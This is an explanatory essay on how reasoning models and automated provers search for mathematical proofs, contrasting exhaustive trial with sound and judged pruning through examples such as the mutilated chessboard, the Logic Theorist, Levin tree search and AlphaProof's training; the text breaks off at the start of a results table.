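# How reasoning models search for proofs: pruning dead ends by judgement and by exhaustive trial

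## Reasoning models, proof strategies and the search tree

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. A person or program searching for a mathematical proof has to choose among many approaches, most of which lead nowhere. They can try every approach up to some limit, or drop the ones that look unpromising and risk dropping the right one. Mathematicians drop approaches all the time, often without being able to explain why one idea looked better than another. Reasoning models do find proofs, but it is harder to establish whether they use similar judgement or succeed mostly by trying more approaches.

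In April 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI models to jumping robots that sometimes clear a six-foot wall but cannot plan a route up Everest. A month later, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof passed all the computer checks that Rubinstein (2026) ran on it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

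### Training on answers that a program can check

Ordinary language models learn from existing text by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can do the scoring. If a question has a known numerical answer, the program only has to compare two numbers. Reinforcement learning with this kind of scoring is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term Lambert also uses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

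OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the model learned in training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approach when the current one was failing, but gives little detail about the method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest version of the model, R1-Zero, shows the mechanism with little else added.

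DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, putting its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then gave one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for using the tags properly. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. To compare the attempts in each group of 16, the training procedure subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation.

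Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and, ignoring the tags, a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the whole text of each correct attempt more likely and that of each wrong one less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, their differences from the average are zero and the model learns nothing about mathematics from the question.

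Because the reward applies to the whole text, an attempt that begins badly, goes back and then reaches the right answer earns the same reward as one that goes straight there, and training strengthens the false start along with the recovery. During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model went back over its own work, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". The training did not specifically reward going back. The simplest explanation is that going back led to more correct answers, but the starting model had also learned from a great deal of human writing in which people change their minds, so the habit may have come partly from there.

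OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes training in nearly the same terms used for o1 two years earlier: reinforcement learning teaches the model to produce a long chain of thought before responding, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.

The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. DeepSeek allowed traces of up to 65,536 tokens per attempt in the later part of R1-Zero's training. Outsiders often do not see the traces. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the raw traces from users and showed a summary generated by the model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the hidden text useful for monitoring. For the unit distance result, it released what it called an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, which Smithsonian Magazine noted was a "rewritten summary" and not the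 original output. Such a summary is a less direct record of the model's computation than the trace. The trace is itself an indirect record, because a reward that depends only on the answer and the tags gives a model no direct incentive to describe accurately how it reached the answer.

### A proof and the search behind it

A finished proof contains very little of the work that went into finding it. Even a number puzzle shows this. The puzzle starts with 2, and each move either doubles the number or adds 3. The claim to prove is that some sequence of moves leads to 14.

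Here is a proof: 2, 4, 7, 14. Double, add 3, double. Anyone can check it in a few seconds, and nothing in it indicates whether its author saw the answer at once or spent an hour on it. A searcher with no insight at all would have to write out the possibilities, doubling on the upper branch each time and adding 3 on the lower:

```
2
├── 4
│   ├── 8    → 16 or 11
│   └── 7    → 14 or 10
└── 5
    ├── 10   → 20 or 13
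    └── 8    → 16 or 11
```

This is a search tree, the branching set of choices open to a prover. Its branching factor, the number of choices at each step, is 2, and the goal is at depth 3, three steps from the start. A branching factor of *b* and a depth of *d* give *bᵈ* paths, so here there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, one of which ends at 14.

A dead end is a branch that contains no proof. The number 10 is a dead end because both moves make a number larger. From 10 the searcher can go to 20, which is already too big, or to 13, from which either move overshoots 14. But 10 is closer to 14 than 7 is, so a searcher who always went to the number nearest the target would wrongly prefer 10 to 7. Whether a branch is a dead end depends on the tree, and the searcher may have no way of knowing. A searcher can also mistake a branch that contains a proof for a dead end. No path through 5 reaches 14 within three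 moves of the start, so a search that stopped at depth 3 would find no proof in that branch, although the path 5, 8, 11, 14 reaches the target with one more move.

So far, every choice has been about which move to make next. A proof strategy is a higher-level plan for making those choices. One strategy for the puzzle is to work backwards. The number 14 can only have come from 7, by doubling, or from 11, by adding 3. If it came from 7, the number before that must have been 4, because 7 is odd and doubling cannot produce an odd number. And 4 is twice 2. Working backwards uses the same moves as before but removes most of the choices.

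If the target is 3,000,000 instead, following paths forward one at a time will never reach it, however well the steps are chosen. The number 2 is not a multiple of 3, and neither doubling nor adding 3 can turn a number that is not a multiple of 3 into one that is, but 3,000,000 is a multiple of 3. Finding that argument requires giving up the attempt to reach the target and trying to prove that it can't be reached. Research mathematicians face a similar choice between proving a conjecture and looking for a counterexample. For decades, the prevailing belief was that the unit distance conjecture was true, but it was false. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that it was fair to say everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

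A bad step wastes the branch beneath it. A bad strategy can waste every step that follows, however well the prover chooses each one.

### A tree outside the model

AI systems now find proofs in two main arrangements, which differ in where the search tree is kept. In external tree search, a separate program keeps the tree and uses a model to suggest moves. To determine what each move does, most recent systems use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to verify them.

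At any point in a Lean proof, the state consists of the available facts and the goals that remain. A tactic is a short command that changes the state, for instance by simplifying an expression or splitting a goal into cases. When no goals remain, the proof is complete, and Lean's kernel, the trusted core of the program, checks that it is valid. *LeanDojo-v2* (2026), which describes a software library for work on Lean proofs, treats each state as a node of the search tree and each tactic as an edge from one node to the next.

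AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its search as a repeating cycle. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current Lean state and produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. The search program uses both to choose where in the tree to work next. Lean then runs the chosen tactic and returns either an error or a new state, which becomes a new node. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of computation on each.

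This tree is less regular than the number puzzle's in two ways. First, a tactic is a string of text, so neither the list of possible moves nor the branching factor is fixed. AlphaProof samples a limited number of tactics from its network, and samples more along paths that seem important. Second, some tactics split one goal into several, all of which must be proved for the branch to succeed. For example, proving "P and Q" requires proving both P and Q.

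Lean checks only whether each move in the search is legal, so it accepts legal moves that lead away from a proof. In the number puzzle, a checker of this kind would confirm that doubling 5 gives 10, but would not assess whether 10 is worth pursuing. In AlphaProof, that assessment comes from the network, which through millions of trials learns, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts it, "to distinguish promising proof paths from dead ends". When a line fails, the search program backs up to an earlier node and expands another. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) treats this pattern as standard for provers of this type.

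### One stream of prose

In single-stream reasoning, one model writes ordinary mathematical prose from beginning to end, with no outside program or explicit tree. When it searches on the page, it starts on an idea, meets an obstacle, writes that the idea fails, and tries another. The abandoned attempt stays in the text and can influence everything the model writes afterwards. No step is checked along the way unless the model checks it itself.

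By July 2025 this arrangement was strong enough for the Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs that Scientific American describes as pages long. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal-level results in natural language. The unit distance proof came about in a similar way. OpenAI attributes it to a general-purpose reasoning model and says that the company neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor "scaffolded" it "to search through proof strategies". Outside mathematicians checked the finished proof.

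A model can write proofs in a formal language without using a search tree. *LeanDojo-v2* also supports whole-proof generation, in which a model writes a complete Lean proof in one go and the checker receives only the finished proof. A Lean proof therefore carries little information about the search that led to it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The checks establish that the steps are valid, but not how many other routes Alpöge and Claude tried.

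Some systems combine the two arrangements. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached a gold-medal-equivalent score at the 2025 Olympiad. A model wrote an informal proof, broke it into lemmas (small intermediate results) and translated each lemma into Lean, where a tree search tried to prove it. If the theorem remained unproved, the model revised the list of lemmas and the search ran again. Harmonic's report, *Aristotle* (2025), gives two broad reasons why a round fails. The strategy may be unworkable, or it may be sound but divided into lemmas too large for the search to prove. Both kinds of failure produce the same result, an unproved lemma, and the revision instructions tell the model to consider both explanations.

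### Three questions about the search

Aristotle's difficulty is general, and it raises questions that matter for judging how these systems work. Pruning means discarding a branch without following it to its end. How does it differ from exhaustive trial in how much work it takes and what it can miss? How does a model's estimate of an approach change as attempts along it fail or partly succeed, and how does that compare with the way people revise their beliefs? How much of either process does a reasoning trace reveal?

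Success rates alone do not show how much a model relies on judgement and how much on exhaustive trial. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The last result depends on both the number of attempts and the quality of the scoring function, and the three figures do not show how much each contributed.

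The two arrangements also leave different evidence. A program that keeps a tree can log every state it visited and every estimate its network gave, so a researcher can count the dead ends and see how long the search spent in each. Single-stream reasoning leaves a trace, in which an estimate appears, if at all, as a remark that some idea looks hopeless. For the unit distance proof, only an abridged version of the trace is public, so readers can count only the abandoned approaches it includes.

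## Exhaustive search and two kinds of pruning

Exhaustive search, also called brute force, tries every branch up to a set number of steps, with no preference among them. It requires a complete list of the choices at each step. If it finds no proof, no proof exists within that limit. Knowing how much work an exhaustive search would take helps show how much judgement went into a given search.

Exhaustive search soon becomes too slow for its guarantee to be useful. Suppose a prover has 30 choices at each step and the only proof is 10 steps long. There are 30¹⁰ sequences of ten steps, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. At a million sequences a second, a computer would need almost 19 years to check them all. If the proof were one step longer, it would need about 560 years.

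If the prover rates the 30 choices at each step and keeps only the best three, 3¹⁰ lines remain, which is 59,049. The prover must still rate all 30 choices at every point it reaches, but that takes fewer than 900,000 ratings.

The risk is that the prover drops the right step. If it keeps the right step with probability 0.9 at each of the ten cuts, independently of the others, it keeps the whole proof with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the search fails about two times in three. To find the proof nine times in ten, it would need to keep the right step about 99% of the time at every cut. Keeping ten choices instead of three might achieve that, but would leave 10 billion lines to check. The odds can be better in real trees, because a theorem may have several proofs and losing one need not mean losing them all.

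### Pruning with and without a proof

The prover in this example uses judged pruning, which discards a branch because it seems unlikely to contain a solution. Sound pruning discards a branch because the searcher has proved that it contains no solution. In the earlier number puzzle, discarding every number above the target of 14 is sound pruning, because no move makes a number smaller. Keeping only the number nearest to 14 is judged pruning, and it misses the proof that goes through 7.

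Sound pruning can save a lot of work. Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann give a small example in *The Science of Brute Force*. The task is to colour the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no two different numbers have the same colour as their sum. There are 2⁹ = 512 colourings. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. Since 2 + 4 = 6, 6 must be blue, so 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three of these numbers are red, which breaks the rule. These deductions rule out all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue. Five more cases rule out the rest, so no colouring works.

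The two kinds of pruning differ most when a search fails. If the searcher has used only sound pruning, there is no solution within the limit, just as if an exhaustive search had failed. If it has pruned by judgement, there may be no solution, or it may have discarded one. When a search finds a proof, the kind of pruning doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

### The mutilated chessboard

Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them if each domino covers two adjacent squares?

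One way to find out is to place dominoes until some uncovered square has no free neighbour, then back up and try another placement. Backing up at that point is sound because no later domino could cover that square, but there are a great many placements to try.

A person who tries this by hand may well place 30 dominoes several times and find each time that the last two squares are not adjacent. After enough failures, most people would suspect that the task is impossible. The suspicion is reasonable, but giving up because of it would mean pruning the whole tree by judgement. If one missing square had been black and the other white, a covering would exist wherever they were, and the same person could still have failed many times before finding it.

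The colours of the squares show that no covering exists. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. This argument rules out every branch of the search tree without placing a domino. It also explains why attempts that place 30 dominoes can't place the last one. Those 30 dominoes cover 30 squares of each colour, so the two remaining squares always have the same colour and can't be adjacent.

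The puzzle was already well known when McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that it would be "very difficult for programmed proof procedures". It is easy to state in formal logic, but the usual proof is not easy to translate. That proof uses the colours of the squares, while the statement needs only squares and dominoes, so a program would have to come up with the colours itself.

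Later experience mostly supports the conjecture for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of constraints. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, reports that the 2018 SAT Competition included boards from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, and that no solver solved the two largest within 5,000 seconds. Many SAT solvers rely on a rule of inference called resolution, and even the shortest resolution proof of the chessboard result grows exponentially with the size of the board. The solvers' pruning was sound, but each deduction ruled out too few assignments for them to finish in time.

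Heule and colleagues then found a short argument that doesn't use colours. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. If a covering contained the horizontal pair, swapping in the vertical pair would give another covering. A solver can therefore ignore every placement that contains the horizontal pair. With this rule and a similar one for groups of three dominoes, they produced a proof for a 50 × 50 board in about a second. The rule guarantees that if a discarded branch held a solution, a branch the solver keeps would hold one too. That is enough to decide whether a covering exists, but it stretches the definition of sound pruning slightly, because the rule doesn't prove that the discarded branches are empty.

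They noticed the patterns while studying proofs that a modified solver had generated, and they argue that programs should find their own short arguments instead of imitating human ones. The new rules are therefore another way to avoid the huge search, besides the colouring argument, though people had to recognise them and apply them to large boards.

### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum algorithm

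The contrast between exhaustive and selective search goes back to one of the first programs that proved theorems, the Logic Theory Machine, or Logic Theorist. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built it in the 1950s to find proofs in elementary symbolic logic. For comparison, they described an exhaustive procedure that starts from the axioms and derives everything that follows in one step, then everything that follows from that, until it reaches the wanted theorem. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) calls this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters could eventually reproduce all the museum's books.

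Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, estimated that the main exhaustive method they compared with the Logic Theorist would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes. They gave the program the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each.

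The Logic Theorist avoided most of the work of searching by starting from the theorem it had to prove. To prove B, for instance, it could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. Working backwards also ruled out many substitutions. Suppose the program has to turn the axiom "p implies (q or p)" into "r implies (r or r)". The axiom starts with p and the target starts with r, so p has to become r. The program can skip every other substitution for p, and this pruning is sound because none of them could produce the target.

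Its similarity test pruned by judgement. The program described each known theorem crudely, by features such as the number of distinct variables, and attempted substitution only in theorems whose description matched the goal's. About one theorem in ten passed, with no guarantee that the rejected ones were useless. Newell and colleagues defended the test on the practical ground that expressions with the same description look alike, so one is likely to be useful in proving the other.

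The program could also try simple subproblems first. Reordering a search doesn't discard any branches, but a search with a time limit, like the Logic Theorist's, may end before it reaches the branches placed last. Ordering can then have the same effect as pruning by judgement.

A known theorem can shorten a proof, but it also adds to the choices at each step, so giving the program more theorems did not always help. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms and one useful theorem, it needed three steps and fifteen minutes. But Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems and 15 minutes with just the axioms and Theorem 2.16, because the longer list led the program into more dead ends.

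Even with the similarity test, the program had to go through its whole list of theorems to find matches. Newell and colleagues describe this as replacing one trial-and-error search with another, in which the program compares descriptions instead of attempting substitutions. A single program can therefore check every theorem for similarity but attempt substitutions with only some of them.

### A proof with a million cases

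The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is probably the best-known recent example of brute force in mathematics. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue without making any triple all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that it is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but no further.

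There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, too many to check one by one. The program split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of selected numbers, and then split each case again. Within a case, it made deductions like those in the example with nine numbers. When it reached a contradiction, it recorded the choices responsible so that it would not repeat that combination. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. A separate check confirmed that the million cases covered every possibility. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later formalised the argument in Coq, a system for checking proofs, in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*.

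The proof is exhaustive across its cases, because the program had to close every one. Within each case, it relied on sound pruning. Judgement also helped decide which number to colour next. Heule and colleagues estimated that the work would take 300,000 processor hours with the solver's standard rule for this choice. After they tuned the rule by hand, it took about 35,000. A bad choice slows the search but cannot lose a solution, because the program examines both colours for whichever number it picks.

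The program could not safely skip cases that merely looked hopeless. For the numbers up to 7,824, exactly one of the million cases contained a valid colouring. A searcher who had sampled a few thousand and seen them all fail would very probably have concluded, wrongly, that no colouring existed. According to *The Science of Brute Force*, local search, a selective method that starts from a complete colouring and keeps making small changes, finds a valid one in about a minute. Anyone can check that colouring, so it doesn't matter that local search ignores most possibilities. But because it ignores them, it could never have shown that the numbers up to 7,825 have no valid colouring.

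In 2016 Heule and colleagues asked whether the theorem also had a proof that people could read, and by 2026 it had at least two. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) presents one that OpenAI's model Astra found. The proof labels the colours +1 and −1. If a triple contains both colours, two of its labels agree and one differs, so multiplying the labels in pairs gives 1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1. If no triple were all one colour, this sum would be −1 for every triple, and so would its average over any family of triples. But the proof constructs a family for which the average cannot be negative in the limit. Like the chessboard argument, it assigns a quantity to the objects and shows that the required total is impossible.

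Days later, *An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Wesley, 2026) gave a seven-page proof without long computation or difficult analysis. So the theorem did not require the enormous case-check, but the check did establish the exact boundary between 7,824 and 7,825, which Leng's theorem does not. Heule and Kullmann had thought a short proof of the exact boundary unlikely, even if someone found one for the theorem.

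### Many attempts by a capable model

Leng's account of how Astra found the proof describes a different mixture. Leng first asked for a much stronger result, a proof for any finite number of colours, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared. The prompt assigned one agent (a copy of the model working on its own part of the task) to an approach from Leng's unpublished work and three others to different routes. A few minutes later, Leng asked for another agent to look for a disproof. After ten hours the system had neither proved nor disproved the statement. Leng then asked for a new proof for two colours, and the system produced one.

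Assigning an agent to each route makes the search exhaustive only over the five routes that Leng and the model had picked from an unlimited number of possible approaches. Leng does not report how many ideas each agent tried within its route, so the failure on the general problem doesn't rule out any of the five, let alone the approaches that weren't picked.

Running the same model many times on the same problem is closer to what people usually mean by brute force. The earlier prover, which keeps three choices out of 30, finds the proof in a single run with probability 0.35. Ten independent runs would find it with probability almost 0.99, after following at most 590,490 lines. If the prover picked that many different lines at random, its chance of finding the proof would be one in a billion. Repeated runs work only because each run is already selective.

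The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the prover rates the steps exactly the same way every time, ten runs are no better than one. A model's attempts usually vary, but if the proof needs a step that the model nearly always underrates, most further attempts will miss it too.

### When hardly any search is left

The essay *Reasoning is not search* argues that people often solve problems without much searching. Its example is a chess combination from one of the author's own games. White was threatening to close the line of attack against the king, using a queen check to gain time. The author found three rook moves that avoided this defence and chose one that gave the rook away. Later, only one move stopped the queen from supporting a white rook that would block the final check. At each point, the author worked out what a good move had to achieve, which left few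 moves to consider. The essay describes this as "constraining the search space until you don't actually have to search anymore".

A commenter objected that chess programs also prune. In alpha-beta pruning, for example, a program stops examining a move once one reply shows it to be worse than a move already found. The author replied that people use structure specific to the position, which may be new to them, and that programs still examine orders of magnitude more positions than people do. People and programs do prune differently, but that doesn't show that people aren't searching, since the author still compared three rook moves. The example is also one person's recollection of a game played a couple of months earlier, and people may not notice or remember the ideas they reject quickly. Newell and colleagues noted in 1958 that trial and error can take place in thought and leave no visible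 sign.

The mutilated chessboard gives a purer example. McCarthy's later comments on *A tough nut for proof procedures* describe an informal contest to find the least creative proof, meaning one that didn't bring in an outside idea such as colours. Marvin Minsky's entry starts with the diagonal of two squares next to a missing corner. Both squares need dominoes that reach into the next diagonal, which has three squares, so one of those three is left over. Its domino must reach into the diagonal of four, leaving three, and so on. When the count reaches the long diagonal, exactly three of its eight squares are covered. Dominoes from the opposite side cover three more, so the last two squares have no free neighbours.

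Minsky's argument requires no guessing or backtracking, because the number of dominoes that cross from each diagonal to the next is forced. But someone had to decide to count along diagonals, and nothing in the puzzle's rules suggests doing so. Choosing what to count is itself a search, over ideas instead of domino placements.

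## How learned guidance shrinks a proof search

The Logic Theorist used a similarity test written by hand. Most provers now learn what to prefer from existing proofs and from their own attempts, and the search usually uses this knowledge in two forms. A policy is a probability distribution over the next step. At some point in a proof it might give induction a probability of 0.4, a split into cases 0.1, and an obscure rewriting 0.00001. A value estimate predicts how likely a partial attempt is to succeed, or how much work remains. The search program uses the policy to choose what to try and the value estimate to choose whether to continue an attempt.

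Either can be wrong. The program may prefer a natural-looking step that leaves a hopeless goal to an odd one that leaves an easy goal. If it always followed its current best guess, it would never discover such mistakes, so it also needs a selection rule that sometimes sends it back to neglected branches.

### The selection rule

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, used a rule that many later systems have adapted. At each node of the tree, the program gives every available step *a* a score and takes the step with the highest one:

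```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)
```

*Q(a)* is the current estimate of the step's value, from 0 to 1, and reflects what the search has found beneath that step so far. *P(a)* is the policy's probability for the step. *n(a)* is the number of times the search has taken the step from this node, and *N* is the total for all steps from the node. *c* sets the weight of the second term.

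The second term is a bonus, largest for steps to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely taken. A step's bonus shrinks each time the search takes that step and grows slowly as the search takes others.

Suppose *c* is 1 and a node has two steps, with 16 visits between them. Step A has a probability of 0.8, a value of 0.6 and 15 visits. Step B has a probability of 0.2, a value of 0.5 and one visit. A scores 0.6 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.8, and B scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.9. The search tries B, although A has the higher probability and value. If that visit lowers B's value to 0.3, the search returns to A. As long as A's value stays at 0.6, the search will take A 25 times in a row before B's bonus is large enough for it to try B again.

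Each pass through the tree, or simulation, begins at the root and follows the highest scores down to a node the search has not yet opened. The network proposes steps from there and estimates the node's value. The program then uses that estimate to update the values and visit counts back up the path, so a low estimate deep in the tree lowers the scores of the choices that led there.

The rule never discards a step for good, but like the Logic Theorist's ordering, it can amount to judged pruning when time is limited.

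### How much a policy can save

A proof search gets no reward until the proof is complete. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) point out that when rewards are that rare, AlphaZero's kind of search treats all branches alike unless a learned or hand-written estimate guides it. They knew of no limit on its running time that depended on the quality of the estimate. Their alternative, Levin tree search, uses only a policy, and its running time has a limit that depends on the quality of that policy.

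The method multiplies the policy's probabilities along a path to get the probability of the whole path. It then divides the path's length by that probability and always opens the node with the smallest result. If a proof has *d* steps and the policy gives the whole proof a probability of π, the search opens at most *d*/π nodes before finding a proof.

Let *C* be *d*/π for the proof that the search reaches first. The search opens nodes in increasing order of *d*/π, so every path it has opened by then has a *d*/π of at most *C*. A path of length *k* must therefore have a probability of at least *k*/*C*. The probabilities of separate paths add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most *C*, and the search has opened at most *C* nodes.

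Ranking nodes by probability alone would not work. If one branch never forks, its probability might stay at 1/2 at every depth, and the search would follow it forever without opening a neighbouring node of probability 1/4.

Suppose a proof has ten steps and the policy gives each correct step a probability of 1/2. The bound is then 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 nodes, however many alternatives there are at each step. With 30 choices per step, an exhaustive search would have about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ sequences to try.

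Now suppose the policy gives one of the ten steps a probability of only one in a million. The bound becomes 10 × 2⁹ × 10⁶, or about 5 × 10⁹, which is 500,000 times the previous bound.

The policy still helps with this proof, because the savings on the nine ordinary steps far outweigh the extra work caused by the surprise. If the policy had no preference among the 30 choices, the same formula would give a bound of 5.9 × 10¹⁵. With two such surprises, the guided bound is 2.6 × 10¹⁵, and most of the advantage is gone. With three, it is about 200,000 times the unguided bound. Guidance therefore saves work on proofs that resemble what the policy learned from, but adds work if a proof departs from it often enough.

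These figures are upper limits. Orseau and colleagues note that in a binary tree, with a policy that favours no branch, reaching a goal ten steps down takes closer to 2,000 expansions than to the limit of 10,240. But *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) cites a lower bound by Orseau and Lelis showing that, for any policy, there are sets of problems on which every algorithm must, in the worst case, expand a number of nodes proportional to *d*/π.

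The searcher can guard against such surprises by spreading 1% of the policy's probability evenly over all 30 choices, so that no step's probability falls below one in 3,000. This lowers the bound for the proof with one surprise from 5 billion to about 17 million, and raises the bound for the ordinary proof by only 10%. But it requires a complete list of choices, which a prover whose steps are strings of text does not have.

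Levin's bound also depends on a single proof. When a theorem has many proofs, sampling whole attempts from the policy can be quicker. Suppose there are 100 ten-step proofs, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The Levin bound is a million nodes. But a random ten-step attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one of the proofs, so repeated sampling takes at most 10,000 steps on average.

### What AlphaProof tries

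AlphaProof searches among Lean tactics using a policy, a value estimate and an adapted version of AlphaZero's selection rule. Hubert and colleagues give it a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, so its value estimate is a forecast of how many tactics the proof still needs. The program converts this forecast to a 0-to-1 scale by starting at 1 for one remaining tactic and multiplying by 0.99 for each additional one, so 70 remaining tactics give a value of about 0.5.

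When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch towards the number of tactics remaining. Two goals that need 10 tactics each count as 10, while goals that need 2 and 18 count as 18, so the search favours even splits. It then tends to work on the goal that looks hardest, because if that goal has no proof, any time spent on the others is wasted.

The network samples six tactics when the search opens a node. The program discards those that Lean rejects and merges any that lead to the same state. Merging loses nothing because any steps that finish the proof from one copy also finish it from the other.

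After that, the policy has little influence. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues published, the search takes the 200th root of each probability before using it in the selection rule, which brings nearly all of them close to 1. A tactic with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus only about 3% larger than one with a probability of 0.001. The policy mainly affects which six tactics enter the tree, while the value estimates and visit counts largely determine how the search divides its time among them.

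Under the published formula, a node gets a second batch of tactics only after about 2,150 visits, and a whole search in the main benchmark comparisons ran for 4,000 simulations. At most nodes, therefore, the search never tries a tactic outside the first batch. This is a severe form of pruning by judgement, although a new search of the same theorem would draw a new sample of tactics.

### Training on 80 million statements

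The network first learned to predict text, from about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate people, from 300,000 pairs of states and tactics in Mathlib, Lean's main library of proofs. In the longest stage, it learned from its own searches.

That stage needed a vast supply of problems because each theorem is a separate starting point, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. Google DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, often in several ways, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but they were still precise statements that a prover could try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof spent half its attempts on disproofs.

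A program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker set each statement's simulation budget and priority. A new statement began with 250 simulations. Each recent failure raised the budget by 17%, up to 16,000, so ten failures brought it to about 1,200. Statements that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts kept full priority. Those it had consistently failed to solve dropped to a tenth of that priority, and those it solved every time dropped to a thousandth. Most of the effort therefore went to problems that the network could solve only some of the time.

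Hubert and colleagues trained the network only on searches that ended in a proof or a disproof, so no training example labelled a step as a dead end. The value estimate was trained to predict how many tactics remained in finished proofs, so its estimates for dead ends were extrapolated from positions that did lead to a proof. Failure has more effect within a single search, where unfavourable estimates and accumulating visits turn the program away from a branch.

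This stage took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about another 100,000 TPU days.

### Adapting to one hard problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can improve its guidance for that problem, a procedure that Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, repeating this for up to 15 rounds until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem in the same way as before.

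If success on easier variants raised the probability of a crucial step from one in a million to one in a thousand, Levin's bound for the original problem would fall a thousandfold. The method works only if some variants are both easy enough to prove and close enough to the original to need the same step.

All three of AlphaProof's solutions at the 2024 Olympiad came from this procedure. Four of the five problems it attempted asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini first proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. This pruning was sound because Lean checked a disproof of every answer that AlphaProof discarded, but its effectiveness varied widely. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth, the hardest in the competition.

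### Better guidance or more search?

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. They kept both sets out of its training.

| Method | Compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
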